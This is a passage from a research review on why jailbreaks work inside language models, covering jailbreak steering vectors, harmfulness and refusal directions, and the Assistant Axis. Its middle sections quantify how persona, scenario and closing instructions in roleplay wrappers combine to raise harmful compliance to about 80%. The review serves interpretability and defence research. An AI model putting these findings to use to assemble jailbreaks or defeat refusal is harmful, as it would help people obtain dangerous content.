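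The jailbreak types were easy to tell apart, but their vectors pointed in broadly similar directions. Cosine similarities were mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 in the 2024 version and averaged 0.49 to 0.66, depending on the model, in the published version. Random vectors with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity near zero, but a language model's activations tend to occupy a narrow cone, which can raise the similarity between unrelated vectors. To check for this, Ball and colleagues computed two control vectors, one for translating the request into Italian, which rarely works as a jailbreak, and one for happy as opposed to sad statements. Both were less similar to the jailbreak vectors than the jailbreak vectors were to each other, though the gap was smaller in MPT.

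Some of the similarity between the vectors may come from the extra instructions that most of the successful jailbreaks put around a request. The Italian control doesn't rule this out, because translation only replaces the request's words. The dataset contained a closer control, a prompt that reverses one jailbreak's rules against refusing but keeps nearly the same length and form. It succeeded on 5% of requests in Vicuna 13B, compared with 84% for the original. If its vector were much less similar to the others, that would be better evidence that the similarity has to do with jailbreaking.

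### Subtracting one type's vector from another

Ball and colleagues tested transfer on 20 successful examples of each effective jailbreak type, none of which they had used to build that type's vector. They scaled all the vectors to the same length and subtracted one at a time from the activations at a middle layer. The success rate before steering was 100% because they had chosen only successful examples. In the four easier models, jailbreak vectors lowered the average success rate across all jailbreak types to between 0% and 14%, depending on the vector, while a random vector of the same length lowered it only to between 57% and 71%. In the Llama models, the success rate was 0% to 18% with jailbreak vectors and 57% to 85% with random vectors, but those tests used only 37 or 50 examples in total.

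The vector from optimised suffixes stopped every jailbreak in the test sets of the three models that had one. Other vectors were less reliable. In Vicuna 13B, the vector from a jailbreak that asks for an encyclopedia article left 35% of the roleplay examples successful. The weakest pairing, in MPT, left 55% successful. Results for single pairings are rough because each has only 20 examples. Even if the true success rate were 10%, a test of that size would show no successes 12% of the time. The averages for the easier models are more dependable because each covers 240 to 280 examples.

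The random vectors lowered the jailbreaks' success rate partly by damaging the output. In one case the rate fell to 0% because the model produced only a line break. Most jailbreak vectors instead produced a direct refusal, so comparing success rates probably understates the difference between the two kinds of vector. Adding the jailbreak vectors to plain harmful requests made the models comply far more often than adding a random vector did.

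Subtracting the vectors also lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by up to 2.8 points in the Vicuna models and MPT, up to 5 points in the Llama models and 16 points in Qwen. Qwen also had the best transfer results, with at most 1% of jailbreaks still working whichever vector was subtracted, so the edit may have been stronger in that model. Ball and colleagues expect tuning the strength and layer of the edit to reduce the loss. They left other benchmarks to future work, and the most important missing measurement is the refusal rate on harmless requests.

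*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) found similar transfer in LLaVA-1.5 7B, which accepts images as well as text. A jailbreak direction estimated from one dataset worked about as well on others, with success rates differing by at most 1.7 percentage points. However, transfer between datasets is an easier test than transfer between attacks as different as roleplay and suffixes.

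### A weaker harmfulness signal

Ball and colleagues then asked whether the jailbreaks have a common effect on how the model represents harm. They had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one with most of the same words and sentence structure, then took the difference between the mean activations for the two versions at the end of the instruction. This harmfulness vector had a moderate to high negative cosine similarity with the jailbreak vectors in every easier model except MPT, so adding a jailbreak tended to move the activations away from harmfulness.

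For plain harmful requests, the activations' similarity to the harmfulness vector rose sharply towards the end of the instruction. It was clearly lower at that point for most successful jailbreaks, though the difference was much smaller in MPT.

The size of the drop did not predict how well a jailbreak worked. Two jailbreak types that mix the harmful request with creative writing tasks lowered the signal most, but one of them succeeded on only about 30% of requests in Vicuna 13B and Qwen. A roleplay jailbreak that casts the model as an evil confidant lowered the signal less in Qwen but succeeded on 96% of requests.

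To find out how much of the transfer depends on harmfulness, Ball and colleagues used projection removal to delete the harmfulness component from each jailbreak vector, then repeated the steering test. The table gives the average percentage of jailbreaks that still succeeded after steering.

| Model | Jailbreak vectors | Harmfulness removed | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3 | 48.0 | 66.2 |
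| Vicuna 7B | 2.4 | 39.7 | 56.5 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1 | 29.6 | 61.3 |
| MPT 7B | 4.5 | 6.6 | 71.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 58.3 | 80.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.5 | 18.8 | 85.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.1 | 35.4 | 57.2 |

(For Llama 3 8B, the paper's summary gives 35.4% with harmfulness removed, the same figure as for Llama 3.2 3B. The detailed results average 18.8%, so the summary figure looks like a copying error.)

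In most models, the vectors lost much of their effect when the harmfulness component was removed, but on average they still worked better than a random vector. MPT is again the exception. Its vectors worked almost as well as before, so what they have in common is mostly something other than this harmfulness direction.

Removing the harmfulness component from the vectors hardly changed how similar they were to one another. Most of their similarity must therefore come from something else, yet in most models the harmfulness component accounts for much of their ability to stop jailbreaks. A high cosine similarity between two jailbreak vectors is therefore weak evidence that the jailbreaks work in the same way. The rest of what the vectors share may include other causes of compliance, or may just reflect the presence of extra instructions. Ball and colleagues add that a single difference in means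 may not capture all of the model's representation of harm, so the removal may have been incomplete.

### Whether the signal is harm or refusal

These results seem to conflict with evidence that models still represent requests as harmful during a jailbreak. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, cite a finding by Zou and colleagues that the model represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks. That experiment used a Vicuna model and two jailbreak types. Ball and colleagues found the largest drops in represented harmfulness in Vicuna 13B.

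The conflict may come from where Ball and colleagues read the activations. In the 2024 version, the last instruction token is the tag that marks the end of the instruction. This tag is one of the template tokens, where Zhao and colleagues found refusal to be clearer than harm. The harmfulness vector may therefore be partly or mainly a refusal vector. If so, the drop would show that successful jailbreaks suppress refusal, which is nearly true by definition.

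Ball and colleagues checked their vector by adding it to harmless questions, and the models began to refuse. Vicuna 13B, for example, declined to suggest online communities about gardening. Either kind of direction can have this effect, so a more informative test would be to ask the model whether a request is harmful, as Zhao and colleagues did.

The researchers knew of this problem and built a second harmfulness vector by averaging activations over all the instruction tokens. The drops were smaller with this vector in every easier model except MPT, which we would expect if the first vector partly measured refusal. But averaging also includes many tokens that carry little information about harm, which could weaken a real harmfulness signal too.

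### Movement towards harmless prompts

In *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, Lin, He and colleagues (2024) compared successful and failed attempts using the same attack. They took 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts of similar format and length, and reduced the activations at the end of each prompt to two dimensions. They then measured how far the successful and failed jailbreak prompts had moved along the direction from the harmful centre to the harmless one, which they call the acceptance direction.

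In Llama 2 7B, the two centres were about 90 units apart, and the plain harmful requests started 85 units from the harmless centre. Failed suffix attacks averaged 73 units from it, and successful ones 46. In the two other Llama models, successful attempts were also closer to the harmless centre than failed ones for all three attacks tested. The exception was Gemma 7B, where successful PAIR rewrites were slightly further from the harmless centre than failed ones. Gemma also separated harmful and harmless prompts poorly to begin with. Some groups were very small, with only one successful example of one attack in Llama 3 8B.

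Ball and colleagues' finding that the size of the drop doesn't predict success across jailbreak types also appears in Lin and colleagues' data. In Llama 2 7B, failed PAIR rewrites were only 38 units from the harmless centre, closer than the successful suffix attacks, and they were also closer in the other models. One possible reason is that rewriting can remove some of the harm from a request. Lin and colleagues counted unrelated answers as failures, so some rewrites may have become fairly harmless and still been counted as failed attacks.

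Lin and colleagues also tested whether movement in the acceptance direction helps cause a jailbreak's success. Suffixes optimised partly for this movement succeeded on 62% of requests in Llama 2 13B, compared with 26% for ordinary suffixes. The same change had mixed effects on a second attack, which evolves readable prompts. In Gemma, it lowered that attack's success from 60% to 46%. The new prompts transferred to other models no better than the old ones. Lin and colleagues suspect that each model represents harmfulness differently.

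### Signs of success that do not carry over

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Ball and colleagues. They assembled 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 attack methods and 300 harmful requests, and ran them on five models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They trained probes to predict, from the activation at the last prompt token, whether each attempt would succeed. Some probes were linear, meaning they relied on a single direction, and others were small neural networks.

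On attack methods in the training data, the probes were more than 80% accurate for three models and at least 70% accurate for the other two. Kirch and colleagues then trained probes on the ten most successful methods, leaving out one at a time. Accuracy on the omitted method typically averaged below 70% and was often worse than guessing. The exception was the Mistral model, which the researchers say had no explicit safety training. They concluded that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt, but acknowledge that there may be universal features their probes could not find.

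The poor transfer has another possible explanation. Attack methods differ widely in how often they work. In Llama 3.1 8B, the median success rate was 4% and the highest was 40%. A probe could therefore do well on familiar methods by recognising the method and predicting its usual result, and Ball and colleagues' clusters suggest that methods are easy to recognise. Such a probe would be useless on a new method even if every jailbreak worked in the same way.

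Another difference is that Ball and colleagues compare prompts with and without a jailbreak, while Kirch and colleagues compare successful jailbreaks with failed ones. If every jailbreak weakens the harmfulness signal, even when it fails, this effect would appear in all of Ball and colleagues' vectors but would do little to help Kirch and colleagues' probes tell success from failure. Lin and colleagues' data partly support this possibility, because failed attempts had also moved towards the harmless prompts in all four of their main models.

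### One component, several causes

The transfer results show that the same edit can stop very different jailbreaks, but not that those jailbreaks succeed for the same reason. Subtracting a jailbreak vector usually adds some of the harmfulness vector, which could stop even a jailbreak that did not weaken the harmfulness signal.

Optimised suffixes seem to work through a different mechanism from other jailbreaks. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) blocked the flow of information from the suffix to later tokens in Gemma 2 2B. Blocking the path to the template tokens made the jailbreaks fail almost every time, while blocking other paths did so only occasionally. They also copied what attention had added at the template tokens from successful attacks into failed ones, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded. These experiments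 go beyond Arditi and colleagues' measurements of attention because they changed whether the attacks succeeded.

Ben-Tov and colleagues also measured how much each part of the prompt contributes to the last template token. Suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as other kinds of added text, including a handwritten jailbreak that demands agreement. The harmful request contributed very little. A suffix may therefore weaken the harmfulness signal by blocking information about the request from reaching the template tokens. Handwritten jailbreaks do this much less, so if they weaken the same signal, they probably do it in another way.

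Attacks can also differ in whether they suppress the harmfulness signal, the refusal signal or both. According to *HARC*, a persona prompt suppressed refusal but left harmfulness active, PAIR rewriting suppressed harmfulness but left refusal active, and disguising the request as code suppressed both. A vector that mixes the two signals, as Ball and colleagues' vector may, could make all three effects look the same.

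Kumar and Ahuja analyse successful jailbreaks from Kirch and colleagues' dataset one at a time, rather than looking for a common explanation. They copy activations from the plain request, which the model refuses, into the jailbreak prompt. They change one sparse-autoencoder feature at one token at a time, choosing the most useful change at each step. In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of six to eight changes in the early layers was enough to make the first word of the answer match the original refusal. Like Chowdhury and colleagues' exchanges of activations, this method is less likely to overpower the jailbreak than adding a fixed vector is.

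One roleplay jailbreak tells the model it is in a developer mode. The model refused again after two changes at a middle layer, which strengthened a feature that responds to harmful requests and weakened one that responds to harmless coding requests. The jailbreak therefore seems to succeed partly by weakening the model's representation of harmfulness, and its resemblance to ordinary programming work may explain the rest. This interpretation is uncertain because the labels for such features are unreliable. When Kumar and Ahuja repeated the analysis at an early layer, the last change needed to restore refusal strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions, which they could not explain.

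## Roleplay jailbreaks taken apart by component

A roleplay jailbreak usually assigns the model a character, describes a situation, and ends with instructions about the answer. Any of these parts could be what stops the model from refusing. Chowdhury and colleagues tested the parts separately and in combination, then edited activations to find out which internal changes matter.

The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, all from 2024, and Qwen3 14B from 2025. The harmful requests came from AdvBench (520) and HarmBench (400), and each had a matched harmless version. Each of the four roleplay wrappers gave the model a professional role in a different setting, such as academic research or the military. Without a wrapper, the models refused between 41% and 99% of the harmful requests, depending on the model and test set. Averaged over the four wrappers, the refusal rate fell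 to 10% or less. Qwen3 refused 99.4% of the plain AdvBench requests and none of the wrapped ones.

### Retention at the request, transfer at the answer

To find out whether a wrapper obscures the difference between harmful and harmless requests, Chowdhury and colleagues compare two differences in means. The first, $r$, compares plain harmful requests with their harmless versions. The second, $\delta$, makes the same comparison with both sets inside the wrapper. The score measures how much of $r$ survives in $\delta$:

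$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

A score of 1 means harmful and harmless requests are as far apart along the original direction as they were without the wrapper. A score of 0 means they no longer differ along that direction. The researchers call the score harmfulness retention when they compute it over the request tokens, and refusal transfer when they use the template tokens just before the answer.

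In the earlier two-dimensional example, plain harmful requests average (4, 1) and harmless ones (1, 1), so $r$ is (3, 0). If a wrapper moves these averages to (1.5, 3) and (1.2, 3), $\delta$ is (0.3, 0) and the score is 0.1. Both averages move from 1 to 3 on the second axis, but the subtraction cancels that shift. So neither measure can detect a change that the wrapper makes equally to harmful and harmless prompts.

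The requests that each model refused in plain form were split by whether the wrapper reversed the refusal. On AdvBench, in the last quarter of the layers, retention for reversed refusals was 0.75 to 0.80, but transfer was only 0.09 to 0.14 in the three older models, compared with 0.26 to 0.30 where the refusal held. The pattern was the same on HarmBench, with mostly higher scores. None of Qwen3's refusals held, so it has no second group to compare, but its transfer for reversed refusals was also low, at 0.07.

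Retention was about the same whether or not the model still refused, so only transfer distinguished the two groups. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that harm is clearer at the request tokens, while refusal is clearer at the template tokens. It is also compatible with the weaker harmfulness signal that Ball and colleagues found in successful jailbreaks, since they made their main measurement at the end of the prompt.

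However, transfer was low even when the model still refused. A score of 0.3 means the wrapper had already removed most of the original difference, so low transfer alone can't explain why a jailbreak succeeds. The gap between the two groups is more relevant, but some wrappers left few refusals to compare. In Llama, for example, only four AdvBench refusals held under the academic wrapper. The gap persisted when the researchers used one reference direction for both groups and left out wrappers with too few remaining refusals.

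The contrast between the request and the start of the answer is partly due to the architecture. A token can draw only on earlier tokens, so instructions placed after the request can't change the request's activations. The prompts also differed in the Llama and Qwen models, where the plain requests came with a short system message and the wrapped ones did not. Gemma's template does not accept system messages, so its two conditions did not differ in this way, and it still had the same pattern, with a retention of 0.80 and a transfer of 0.11. The system message is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though it may have affected the size of the scores in the other models.

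The pattern also appeared in a larger model and with other prompts. In Llama 3.1 70B, one wrapper raised harmful compliance from 2.5% to 34.2%. For the requests that changed from refusal to compliance, retention was 0.74 and transfer was 0.07. The researchers also tried automatically generated roleplay prompts on 50 requests in each of the three older models. At least one of three prompts succeeded on 46% to 62% of the requests, and retention was again high and transfer low.

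### What each component adds

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the components on 257 AdvBench and 200 HarmBench requests, keeping the system message the same. They ran each request with all eight combinations of persona, scenario and closing instructions. The persona specifies who should answer and what their assignment is. The scenario presents the request as part of a situation, and the closing instructions set the task, the rules and the form of the answer. The table gives the average percentages of refusals and harmful answers for the three older models. The remaining responses were neither.

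| Parts around the request | Harmful compliance | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 78.0 |
| Persona | 17.7 | 73.3 |
| Scenario | 19.3 | 64.0 |
| Instructions | 26.4 | 64.6 |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5 | 23.6 |
| Persona and instructions | 50.9 | 40.3 |
| Scenario and instructions | 65.8 | 23.7 |
| All three | 80.2 | 4.4 |

No single part had a large effect, but any two together brought harmful compliance to at least 50%. Averaged over all four models, adding the scenario to the closing instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 percentage points, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7. Adding the persona to both raised it by only 12.4.

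That last figure understates the persona's importance because compliance was already high with the other two parts present, which left less room for an increase. In the three older models, the persona converted about 42% of the responses that were not yet harmful, compared with 54% for the scenario added to the instructions and 58% for the instructions added to the scenario. The persona also had a larger effect when only one other part was present, adding 24.5 points to the instructions and 31.2 to the scenario. Averaged over the six orders of adding the parts, the persona accounts for about 15 of the 66 points that the full wrapper adds, the scenario for 24 and the instructions for 27.

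The instructions may contribute partly by making the answers more substantial. Prompts that combined a persona with a scenario had almost the same refusal rate as prompts that combined a scenario with instructions, about 24%, but those with instructions produced harmful compliance 15 percentage points more often. Without the instructions, more of the answers were neither refusals nor useful for the harmful purpose.

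The judging adds a good deal of uncertainty. The model judges marked 9,302 of the 58,496 responses as uncertain, including 8,001 they had counted as harmful compliance. Even if every uncertain or unclassified response were relabelled in the least favourable way, the effect of adding the scenario would be at least +9.9 points and that of adding the instructions at least +17.9. If those responses could fall in any category, the persona's effect could be anywhere from −26.5 to +46.3 points. Errors are unlikely to all favour one side, but without a human audit of the labels, the persona's 12.4-point effect is much less secure than the other two.

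### Does roleplay work by changing the persona?

These results count against the simplest version of this idea, in which roleplay jailbreaks work mainly because of the assigned character. Prompts with a scenario and instructions but no persona text got harmful answers to about two thirds of the requests.

The model's persona might still change, because a scenario can imply a role without naming one. In the wrapper the researchers studied most closely, the closing instructions also told the model to simulate something, so removing the persona text left some of the roleplay in place. The four personas were respectable professionals, and the results may not apply to jailbreaks that use an amoral character. Retention and transfer also can't detect a change of character that affects harmful and harmless prompts equally, because it would cancel out of both measures. A direct test would measure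 activations along a persona direction, as research on the Assistant Axis does.

### Restoring refusal

Chowdhury and colleagues next tested whether the activations just before the answer influence refusal. Their repair edit adds to those activations $r - \delta$, the part of the harmful–harmless difference that the wrapper removed. With the best layer and strength for each model and wrapper, the edit made the three older models refuse 71% to 100% of the AdvBench requests they had stopped refusing under the wrapper. In Qwen3, it restored nearly all refusals under two wrappers but almost none under a third. Removing the direction of $r$ from the activations for plain requests weakened refusal.

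These results are best cases, because the researchers computed the vectors and chose the settings on the same requests they used to measure the effect. They therefore ran a second experiment on separate requests. For each component, they computed a vector by subtracting the average activation with that component from the average without it. When no persona was present, adding the scenario vector cut harmful compliance by 13 to 72 points, depending on the model, and adding the instructions vector cut it by 11 to 35 points. The persona vector, tested with all three components present, cut it by 16 points in Gemma and had little effect in the other models.

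The scenario vector also raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. The Llama figure averages two neighbouring layers with very different results. At one, the edit cut harmful compliance by 25 to 31 points and raised harmless refusals by about 1 point. At the next, it cut harmful compliance by 71 to 91 points but raised harmless refusals by about 66. A more selective edit may therefore be possible in Llama, but it would stop fewer jailbreaks.

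### Replacing three attention heads

In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers also swapped activations between versions of a prompt, using one wrapper, first for whole layers and then for individual attention heads. Inserting the outputs of three heads from the prompt without the scenario into the prompt with it reduced harmful compliance by 56.2 percentage points on 258 requests (95% interval 49.6 to 62.6). The reverse swap raised compliance by 20.5 points. Much of the scenario's effect thus depends on these heads, but their outputs alone reproduce only part of it.

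Replacing all the heads in that layer reduced compliance by only 37.2 points, so some of the other heads seem to counteract the three. For the closing instructions, replacing the output of an MLP gave the largest reduction, 33.3 points. Replacing a different group of three heads reduced compliance by 29.5 points but had almost no effect in the reverse direction.

These results come from 258 requests that the researchers did not use to choose the heads in this part of the study. But 230 of them had appeared in earlier analyses that may have guided the search for those heads, so the test was not fully independent.

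Replacing the three scenario heads changed refusals of harmless requests by at most 0.4 points. This seems much better than the steering results, but it doesn't show that the edit would preserve good answers. Under this wrapper, only 14% of the answers to harmless requests were useful even before the edit, and 57% were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant.

### No pathway found

Chowdhury and colleagues call the proposed link between the harmful–harmless difference and refusal a "safety relay", and the drop from retention to transfer its "attenuation". Their further tests did not find the pathway that the name suggests, in which a signal travels from the request to the answer.

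The three scenario heads respond to a prompt's wording and may also distinguish carrying out an activity from merely analysing it. Moving their outputs from prompts requesting the activity to prompts requesting analysis cut harmful compliance by 44 to 59 points. But moving outputs between two differently worded requests for analysis also changed compliance, by −12.5 points in one case and +25 in another, so wording alone may explain the first result.

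The researchers also tested whether these components act in a chain. If the MLP that carries part of the instructions' effect worked through the later group of heads, resetting those heads should have undone some of the effect of replacing the MLP's output. Resetting them made no difference, while resetting random heads weakened the effect slightly. For the scenario heads, resetting a suspected later component weakened their effect by 12.5 points, but resetting a nearby control component weakened it by the same amount. Each test used only 32 requests, so the researchers could have missed a weak connection. They also did not establish that the heads affect refusal by changing transfer.

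### Refusal and affirmation heads in seven jailbreaks

*JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) compared a wider range of attacks, with seven jailbreak methods in five models from 2023 and 2024, but edited nothing. He, Xu and colleagues had posted an earlier version, *JailbreakLens*, in 2024 with the same main results. They lacked the computing power to study models above 13 billion parameters.

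The researchers trained probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts at the last prompt token, then found the words that best matched the two ends of each probe's direction. In Llama 2 7B, these were "Sorry" and "Sure". They scored every attention head by how much its output favours the refusal word over the affirmative one:

$$\text{score} = o \cdot w_{\text{Sorry}} - o \cdot w_{\text{Sure}}$$

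Here $o$ is what the head adds to the residual stream, and each $w$ is the vector that the model uses to compute how likely that word is to come next. One head (the refusal head) contributed most to refusals of harmful prompts, and another (the affirmation head) contributed most to affirmative answers to harmless ones. The table gives the activity of the affirmation head, then the refusal head, scaled so that the affirmation head's activity is 1 on harmless prompts and the refusal head's is 1 on plain harmful prompts.

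| Prompts | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 1.00 / −0.08 | 1.00 / 0.56 | 1.00 / 0.43 |
| Plain harmful | −0.02 / 1.00 | −0.34 / 1.00 | 0.16 / 1.00 |
| Nested fiction (DeepInception) | 1.00 / 0.10 | 0.99 / 0.11 | 1.00 / 0.76 |
| Nested task (ReNeLLM) | 1.00 / 0.38 | 0.97 / 0.35 | 0.75 / 1.00 |
| Code disguise (CodeChameleon) | 1.00 / 0.48 | 0.96 / 0.43 | 0.50 / 1.00 |
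| Optimised suffix (GCG) | 0.98 / 1.00 | 0.76 / 0.85 | 0.60 / 0.99 |
| Automated rewriting (PAIR) | 0.98 / 1.00 | 0.78 / 0.91 | 0.52 / 0.69 |
| Evolved prompts (AutoDAN) | 0.02 / 0.76 | 0.08 / 0.83 | 0.47 / 0.65 |
| Mutated templates (GPTFuzz) | 0.07 / 0.28 | 0.11 / 0.87 | 0.46 / 1.00 |

The figures in He et al. don't fully support their conclusion that all the jailbreaks suppress refusal and strengthen affirmation. In Llama 2 7B, optimised suffixes and PAIR rewrites left the refusal head at full strength, as did several other methods in Vicuna 7B. Every jailbreak made the affirmation head more active than plain harmful prompts did, but sometimes only slightly.

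DeepInception, which places the request inside layers of fiction, is the closest of the seven jailbreaks to roleplay. In Llama 2 7B, it made both heads behave much as they do on harmless prompts, but in Vicuna 7B it left the refusal head fairly active. The Vicuna figures are harder to interpret because the affirmative word for that model was "Title", which isn't an obvious sign of agreement.

The more a jailbreak shifted the two heads towards affirmation, the more likely the probe was to classify the prompt as harmless, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 across the five models. Some correlation is expected because the researchers used the probe's direction to choose the words for scoring the heads, and both readings come from the same token. The probe may also partly measure refusal instead of harm, as with other readings from the end of the prompt.

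The most influential heads in Llama 2 7B are in later layers than the three scenario heads in Llama 3.1 8B, partly because the methods differ. The word scores measure only a head's direct contribution to the output, while replacing a head's output also captures its effects on later layers. A head could therefore be important to a roleplay jailbreak and still have a low word score.

Some jailbreaks made the model refuse in its first sentence and then give a harmful answer. In one AutoDAN example, the refusal head was active for the first few words and much less active after that. Measurements taken before the answer, such as refusal transfer, can't capture this change.

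### A late drop in reasoning models

Reasoning models reason at length before they answer, so the refusal signal has more time to change. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) tracked the signal from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning. They trained a linear probe on 256 examples to distinguish refusals from ordinary answers, and used its predicted probability of refusal as a score at every token.

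In several poorly protected models, the score on harmful requests rose during the reasoning and levelled off about as high as in safer models. It then fell sharply over the last few tokens before the answer, which close the reasoning section. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, which resisted harmful requests better, had little or no drop. Cutting the reasoning short made the drop smaller and the model refuse more often, so the content of the reasoning seems to contribute to the drop.

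As in the roleplay study, the refusal signal weakens at fixed template tokens before the answer, and a few attention heads have a large influence. Yin and colleagues scored each head's output with the probe and switched off the heads that lowered the refusal score most. Switching off about 3% of heads brought the attack success rate below 10%. They warn that this may harm the model's other abilities, and that switching off many heads can make the output collapse.

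The two findings may still have different causes. Much of the evidence for the late drop comes from openly harmful requests without a jailbreak, so the drop may reflect weak safety training rather than an attack. The probe may also have learned to detect harmful topics instead of refusal, because its training examples of refusals came from AdvBench and those of ordinary answers came from a general chat collection.

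The two studies also took their measurements at different points. When Chowdhury and colleagues enabled Qwen3 14B's reasoning, the wrappers still produced harmful answers to 91% of AdvBench requests. They measured transfer before the reasoning began, when it was already low, whereas Yin and colleagues found that the refusal score dropped at the end of the reasoning. Tracking the refusal score through the reasoning under a roleplay wrapper would show whether it recovers and drops again or stays low.

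Yin and colleagues also used the size of the drop to choose training examples. From a safety dataset of about 40,000, they selected the 700 with the largest drops and trained two small DeepSeek-R1 models on them. Attack success on JailbreakBench fell from about 32% to 5% in one model and from 31% to 3% in the other, compared with 2.5% and 1% after training on the full dataset. Scores on two tests of reasoning and knowledge changed by at most one point. The other selection methods they compared used at least 5,600 examples, so it is unclear how much of the benefit 700 random examples would have achieved.

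## The Assistant Axis and persona-based jailbreaks

Chowdhury and colleagues' measures can't detect a change of character that affects harmful and harmless prompts equally. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for such a change directly. They computed a direction from the average of many played roles to a model's default assistant character, then tested whether moving the model along it affects jailbreaks that assign a harmful persona.

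### Vectors for hundreds of roles

The researchers used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, with Qwen's reasoning mode switched off. They worked with Claude Sonnet 4 to create 275 roles, from consultant and reviewer to ghost and leviathan, with five system prompts for each. They also prepared 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work. Each model answered every question under every prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. Another 1,200 answers, produced with a neutral system prompt or none, represented the default assistant.

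Models don't always adopt an assigned role, so a second model classified each answer as full role-play, partial role-play (the model still calls itself an AI) or neither. Lu and colleagues dropped the last group and averaged the activations over the answer tokens separately for full and partial role-play. They computed a role vector for each kind that had at least ten answers, so some roles have two vectors, and each model has between 377 and 463 in total.

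The researchers then applied principal component analysis to these vectors. If $v_r$ is a role vector and $\bar{v}$ the average of them all, the first component is the unit vector

$$u_1 = \arg\max_{\lVert u \rVert = 1} \sum_r \big(u \cdot (v_r - \bar{v})\big)^2$$

Each later component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while staying at right angles to the earlier ones. Capturing 70% of the variation between roles took four components in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. In ordinary chat answers, all the components together accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations. Much of the rest probably reflects the answers' topics and wording.

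The first component was very similar in all three models, with a correlation above 0.92 between the roles' positions in any two of them. Bards, ghosts and leviathans were at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at the other. The default assistant was close to the evaluators' end. On a scale where the two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, it was 0.03 from that end, but at least 0.27 from either end of each of the next nine components.

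### From the main component to the Assistant Axis

This suggested that the main difference between personas is how much they resemble the assistant. Lu and colleagues measured that resemblance with a difference in means:

$$a = \bar{h}_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} v_r$$

Here $\bar{h}_{\text{default}}$ is the average activation over the default answers, and $R$ contains only the vectors from full role-play. At the middle layer, this Assistant Axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component. The researchers recommend the contrast because the first component captures whatever varies most, which may differ between models. In Llama 3.1 70B, for example, the default answers were not at one end of the first component.

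Like any difference in means, the axis also picks up differences that have nothing to do with character. An answer counted as full role-play only if the model did not mention being an AI, so the axis partly measures whether a model identifies itself as one. It probably also captures style, since models steered far from the assistant end often produced mystical, theatrical prose. *Many Are My Names* (2026) found that some sparse-autoencoder features that shift a model between assisting and storytelling also move its activations along a similar axis, so role-play and storytelling may share some mechanisms. That study uses its axis only as a measuring scale and does not treat it as the one true assistant direction.

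The axis seems to build on characters that a model learns before chat training. Lu and colleagues steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B towards the assistant and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". The completions mentioned supportive jobs such as therapist and consultant more often, and religious callings less often. Persona vectors for single traits can also form early. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, extracted them from OLMo-3 7B after 0.22% of its pretraining, and these vectors still steered the finished chat model.

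### Steering models under a persona jailbreak

Lu and colleagues first checked that the axis affects identity. They gave the models 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer or debugger, and asked questions like "Who are you?" Unsteered models usually said they were AI systems. When steered away from the assistant, they took on the role's identity more often, and Qwen in particular invented birthplaces and careers.

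The jailbreaks came from a dataset that Shah, Feuillade-Montixi and colleagues created in 2023. It covers 44 categories of harm, including disinformation, cyberbullying and academic cheating. Each category has several personas likely to go along with the harm, system prompts that assign those personas, and questions to ask them. Lu and colleagues sampled 1,100 pairs of system prompt and question. The jailbreaks succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. The model that judged the answers agreed with a human on 91.6% of 200 samples.

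The low rate for the bare questions does not mean that the models refused them, because some are harmless out of context. One asks how to reduce overhead costs, and it becomes a request for help with tax evasion only when the system prompt describes a tax evader. With such questions there may have been no refusal to overcome, so the test covers a broader set of prompts than the usual definition of a jailbreak. The personas were also in the system prompt, which developers can write but ordinary users of a chat service usually can't.

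Under these jailbreaks, steering towards the assistant at a middle layer greatly reduced harmful answers, while refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. The models usually still answered, but harmlessly. When Llama was playing an eco-extremist and was asked how to disrupt businesses, it suggested boycotts and reports to regulators. When Qwen was playing the tax evader and was asked about overhead costs, it gave ordinary business advice. If steering weakens the persona, questions that are harmful only because of the persona should get answers like these. A few of the published steered answers are only partly safe. In one, Gemma endorses drastic action before it recommends seeking help.

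Steering away from the assistant made harmful answers slightly more common, though there was little room for an increase. Lu and colleagues did not compare the axis with random vectors. In Ball and colleagues' experiments, random vectors lowered jailbreak success, partly by damaging the output. Similar disruption could account for some of the reduction in harmful answers from steering toward the assistant, but it would not easily explain why steering away had the opposite effect. Overlap with the refusal direction may also explain some of the reduction, but the small rise in refusals suggests that it is not the main contributor.

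### Persona drift without a jailbreak

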